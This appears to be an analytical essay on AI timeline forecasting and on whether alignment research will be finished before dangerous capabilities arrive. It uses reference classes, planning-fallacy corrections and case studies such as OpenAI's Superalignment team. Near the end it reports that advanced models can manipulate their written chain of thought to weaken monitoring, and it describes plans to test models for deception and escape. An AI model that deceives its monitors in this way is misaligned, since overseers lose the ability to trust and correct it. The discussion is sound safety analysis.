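Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *Taboo "Outside View"* argued for dropping the term because people had stretched it to cover extrapolating trends, averaging several models, deferring to experts and distrusting strange-sounding claims. Research on reference classes doesn't show that all these methods work, so he recommended that forecasters name the method they are using. In the debate about AI timelines, "promises about technology usually slip" and "scores have been doubling" can both pass for the outside view, although the first uses a reference class and the second extends a trend.

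Defenders of the outside view reply that having many possible reference classes does not make the method useless, because tournament forecasters face the same choice and still do well. A forecaster predicting whether a government will fall could look at past governments in that country, coalitions elsewhere or governments during recessions. Good forecasters often try several such classes and then adjust for the details. But tournament questions usually resolve within months, which lets forecasters learn from their mistakes, and superforecasters were among the least accurate groups in Todd's comparison. Their skill may not transfer to a technology whose progress is speeding up.

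### One forecast, two reference classes

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 fits at least two reference classes. It is a promised AI breakthrough, like Simon's chess champion or Musk's self-driving cars, and most of those arrived late. It also resembles recent forecasts of benchmark scores, which mostly underestimated progress, because it concerns work done on computers and extends measured trends. The choice between the classes depends on whether doing a researcher's whole job is more like passing a series of tests or more like driving in any city. Forecasters therefore still have to judge how AI research works, which the outside view was supposed to let them avoid.

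Comparing proportional overruns, as Kahneman and Tversky suggested, does not remove the need to choose. One of the extrapolations by Lifland and colleagues gives September 2027 for the superhuman researcher, ten months after they published it. Multiplying those ten months by the error in three earlier forecasts gives the following dates:

| Earlier forecast | Actual time as a multiple of the forecast | Date for the superhuman researcher |
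|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion, made in 1957 | 4.0 | March 2030 |
| 32% on FrontierMath, made in August 2025 | 0.25 at most | January 2027 or earlier |
| Famous maths problem, made in December 2024 | 0.06 | November 2026 |

The last date has already passed. A guess about an event 30 years away can be off by a much larger factor than a ten-month extrapolation is likely to be.

A better comparison uses the same forecasters' record on the same subject. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI taking over programming in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, the takeover would take 35 months, until March 2028. In August the group put the pace at 70–90%, which gives a date between mid-2027 and January 2028. By November, METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution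 to research speed was five months ahead of the scenario.

The correction therefore changed substantially within seven months, even though the forecasters and the subject stayed the same. A forecaster who uses it should keep a wide range around the result. Lifland's August forecast for an automated coder had a wide range, with a 10% chance of arrival before June 2027 and a 10% chance after October 2070.

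## The argument that alignment work will overrun its deadlines

Alignment research is a planned project, and such projects tend to run late even when planners add a margin for delay. A student can usually still submit a late thesis, but an alignment method may be useless if it is finished after the AI system it was meant for. When that system arrives depends largely on other people's progress.

### Hepburn's schedule

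JJ Hepburn, in *Implication of AI timelines on planning and solutions*, turned this argument into a schedule. It starts in 2021 and assumes a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2051. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Hepburn worked backwards:

1. Take 2036 as the deadline, because a plan that finishes at the median date has an even chance of being too late.
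2. Subtract five years for turning an idea on a whiteboard into something developers can use. This gives 2031.
3. Halve the ten years that remain, to allow for the planning fallacy. This gives 2026.

A median forecast of 30 years has become a five-year research target. Hepburn noted that this would push newcomers to spend less time studying.

The halving is a guess, as Hepburn chose the numbers for ease of demonstration, and past projects suggest other corrections. The psychology students took 1.6 times as long as predicted to finish their theses, a ratio that would leave room for a six-year research plan ending in 2027. The team that wrote a school course took at least 3.2 times as long as it expected, which would leave room for only three years. Hepburn also assumed that the research would overrun but its implementation would not. If both stages took twice as long as planned, the research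 plan would have to end in mid-2023.

An earlier target helps only if researchers choose a smaller project that they expect to finish in five years, because the target itself doesn't shorten the work.

One commenter doubted that a paper from 2026 could give anyone confidence in a system built in 2050, because nobody knew how AI would behave as it grew. The commenter thought researchers would have to start with a theory and keep adapting it. Another objected that alignment research is much harder while models are small, and wanted to test any method on an AI about as intelligent as a dog. Hepburn replied that 2026 was only the planned date, and that with the expected delays the work would finish in 2036. This doesn't fully answer the second objection, because if some of the work has to wait for better models, an early start saves less time than the schedule suggests.

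Hepburn's target year is now almost over. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed "for much longer" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The schedule's other date, the cautious deadline of 2036, may prove a bigger problem because some forecasters now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If transformative AI follows soon afterwards, that deadline was too late.

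### Comparing two dates

Whether alignment work finishes in time depends on the gap between its completion date and the date a dangerous capability arrives. If researchers plan to finish in four years and forecasters expect the capability in five, the plan leaves a margin of one year.

| What happens | Alignment ready | Capability arrives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go as expected | 4 years | 5 years | 1 year to spare |
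| Both take 1.5 times as long | 6 years | 7.5 years | 1.5 years to spare |
| Only alignment takes 1.5 times as long | 6 years | 5 years | 1 year late |
| Alignment takes 1.5 times as long and the capability comes a year early | 6 years | 4 years | 2 years late |

If alignment is planned to take time *A* and the capability time *C*, and the work actually takes *a* and *c* times as long, the time to spare is *cC* − *aA*. When *a* and *c* are equal, a delay lengthens the gap but doesn't change which comes first. In this example, *C* is 1.25 times *A*, so alignment is late only if *a* is more than 1.25 times *c*. The argument therefore needs alignment to slip further than capabilities, which the general tendency of technology projects to slip does not establish.

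Single dates also leave out uncertainty. If the two dates are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, a plan with one year to spare still has a 36% chance of being late. This supports Hepburn's decision to plan for an early arrival instead of the median one.

Someone who moves the alignment date later but leaves the capability date alone needs a reason for treating them differently, and track records provide one. AI systems have recently tended to reach test results sooner than forecast, so those forecasts give no grounds for moving the capability date later. Alignment has no comparable set of forecasts with known outcomes, so any correction to the alignment date has to be based on other kinds of project.

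The capability date arrives when the first of several competing teams succeeds, but every developer of a dangerous system has to make its own system safe. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of doing so in time, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Sharing research would raise each developer's chance, though each would still have to apply the results.

Third, finishing alignment early would do little harm, while finishing late could be disastrous. That is a good reason to set an early target, but it isn't evidence about when the work will finish. It's also not known whether alignment is the harder problem. Eminent physicists dismissed powered flight and nuclear energy not long before engineers achieved them, and alignment could also be easier than it looks.

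### What happened to real schedules

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set the best-known alignment deadline in July 2023. It announced a new team to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then use many copies of it to solve the rest of the problem.

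Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, described its milestones to Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team should know which techniques could align the automated researcher by mid-2025, have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, and have solved the whole problem by mid-2027. Leike said the team had chosen four years partly to ensure the results would still be useful if AI advanced very fast, so the deadline was only partly an estimate of how long the work would take.

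OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The remaining staff of about 25 moved to other work at the company.

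Superalignment is a poor example of the planning fallacy. Its deadline is still in the future, and OpenAI ended the project before anyone could tell whether four years was enough. A forecaster taking the outside view should still count it, because some projects never finish, and only multiplying the planned time doesn't account for that risk.

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after the team ended. In September 2026, it wrote that the automated AI researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 could also work on alignment. That target date is about 21 months after Leike's milestone for a similar system, although the two definitions may differ. OpenAI added that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

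Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set another date in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The company's goal is that by 2027 interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, "can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also wrote that he would bet strongly on having a dependable "MRI for AI", able to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027.

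On those dates, the full diagnostic tool could come three or more years too late even if the research went to plan. Amodei knew this, and argued for restricting chip exports to China partly because a lead of one or two years would let democracies slow down while interpretability research advanced. The 2027 goal is less demanding than the full diagnostic tool, and it is too early to say it has been missed. Much work remained when he set it: Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts inside one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion.

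Some safety work has finished early. In October 2026, Anthropic reported meeting one of the dated goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* more than two months before the deadline of 1 January 2027. The goal was to build an automated system for finding weaknesses in the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. In 24 comparisons with the best entries from outside experts competing for rewards, the system won 23 and tied one. It took one or two days to do what had taken the experts weeks or months. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, and finding holes in a filter is a much narrower task than aligning a superintelligence. Other goals were easier to meet. Anthropic completed one in April by choosing two ambitious research projects and starting them.

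Governments have also moved a safety deadline. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess CVs, exams or loan applications. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Euronews (2025) reported that the European Commission wanted to delay them until December 2027. Legislators agreed, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original date, according to the law firm Cooley. Companies now have 40 months from the Act's entry into force to comply, instead of 24, and until August 2028 for systems built into other products.

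Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. Slow preparation may therefore have been the cause, but postponing the rules was still a political choice. Alignment researchers have no similar power to postpone a competitor's AI system.

### What alignment resembles

These few schedules are too mixed to show how far alignment work usually overruns. The alternative is to compare it with other large efforts. Chris Olah of Anthropic has sketched a scale of how hard alignment might be, which runs from trivial, through the steam engine and the Apollo moon landings, to impossible. A rough estimate published in 2026 puts numbers on parts of that scale:

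| Effort | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | About 1700 to 1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903 to 1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| AI safety and alignment so far | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

One estimate, a personal judgement, is that alignment work is perhaps 10–20% complete. If that is right and the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, the work would be 25–50% complete in five years. The estimate also compares alignment with past projects: researchers have done between 12% and all of the work if alignment needs as much as steam-engine safety did, but less than 1% if it needs as much as Apollo. Chatbots produced most of the underlying figures, and different chatbots disagreed about how much alignment work people had done.

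Person-years also don't measure how people learned. Many steam boilers exploded over the two centuries in which engineers improved them, and each failure showed what to fix. Developers can learn from the failures of today's AI in the same way, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that can escape human control. Adding staff may also do little to speed up alignment if it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

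Raymond Arnold's *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes an informal test of how well people plan when they can't learn by trial and error. Arnold had three junior alignment researchers play *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules. Players normally experiment, but the researchers had to write a complete plan for a level, give each step a probability, and try to succeed the first time.

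Each researcher decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70%. Each made three such predictions, and all nine were wrong. If the predictions had been independent and the 70% figure accurate, the chance of nine failures would have been 0.3^9, or about one in 50,000. They weren't independent, since each person kept working on the same level, but the chance of even three failures in a row would have been only 2.7%.

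A later group, which included more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low chance of success. A third estimated about a 50% chance of success each time, failed three times, and was surprised by the nature of each mistake.

The groups were tiny, and Arnold had no comparison group. He also noted that puzzle designers try to mislead players, which makes puzzles harder than much real research, while a guaranteed solution and clear feedback make them easier. The exercise measured confidence in a plan, so it can't show how late alignment work will be. It does suggest that schedules can become too optimistic when people believe an assumption because their plan needs it. A critic replied that if abstract reasoning about unfamiliar problems is so unreliable, people should distrust predictions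 of catastrophe too. That is fair about reasoning in general, but the players' errors all favoured their plans.

### Help from AI

The main counter-argument is that AI will speed up alignment research too, so past projects are a poor guide to how long that research will take. Leike told Filan that recruiting AI is much easier than recruiting people, because a company only has to buy more chips. But the work that humans still have to do limits the speedup. If AI does 99% of the work in almost no time, the same researchers can produce 100 times as much, but if it does only half, their output at most doubles.

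Some of this help has arrived. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it. The Superalignment team had published work on the same problem in 2023. Anthropic's system for testing filters is another example, and in both cases researchers could measure success. AI has also advanced mathematics much faster than experts expected, but a computer can check a proof, whereas no program can yet certify that a superintelligence is aligned.

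Faster research helps alignment meet its deadline only if alignment speeds up more than capabilities do. If AI doubles the speed of both, the four-year schedule shrinks to two years and the five-year schedule to two and a half, so the year to spare becomes six months. Leike expected alignment to benefit more because it had far fewer researchers. He expected the wider industry to automate ordinary machine-learning experiments anyway, so his team would focus on automating the parts of research specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments to run.

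Help from AI models may also come late. Leike's team had tried using GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, for alignment research and found it wasn't capable enough. A model that can do most of the research may also be able to help build a more dangerous successor. Leike accepted this but thought there would be time to use the model first, because training a successor takes months.

Researchers would also have to trust the model's work. Filan objected that a good automated alignment researcher would need creativity, the ability to plan and a deep understanding of how AI can go wrong, abilities that would also make a hostile system dangerous. In response, Leike proposed giving the model small, well-defined tasks and separately measuring how good it was at deceiving people or escaping. His team also planned to train deceptive models to check whether its tests would detect them.

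Those checks may be getting harder. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that this method was losing its value because advanced models can manipulate what they write and can sometimes finish complex tasks without writing any reasoning. Even so, Pachocki thought the need to build defences was the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. Kahn called that argument circular. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. A slowdown would give late alignment work more time, provided the other leading developers slowed down too.
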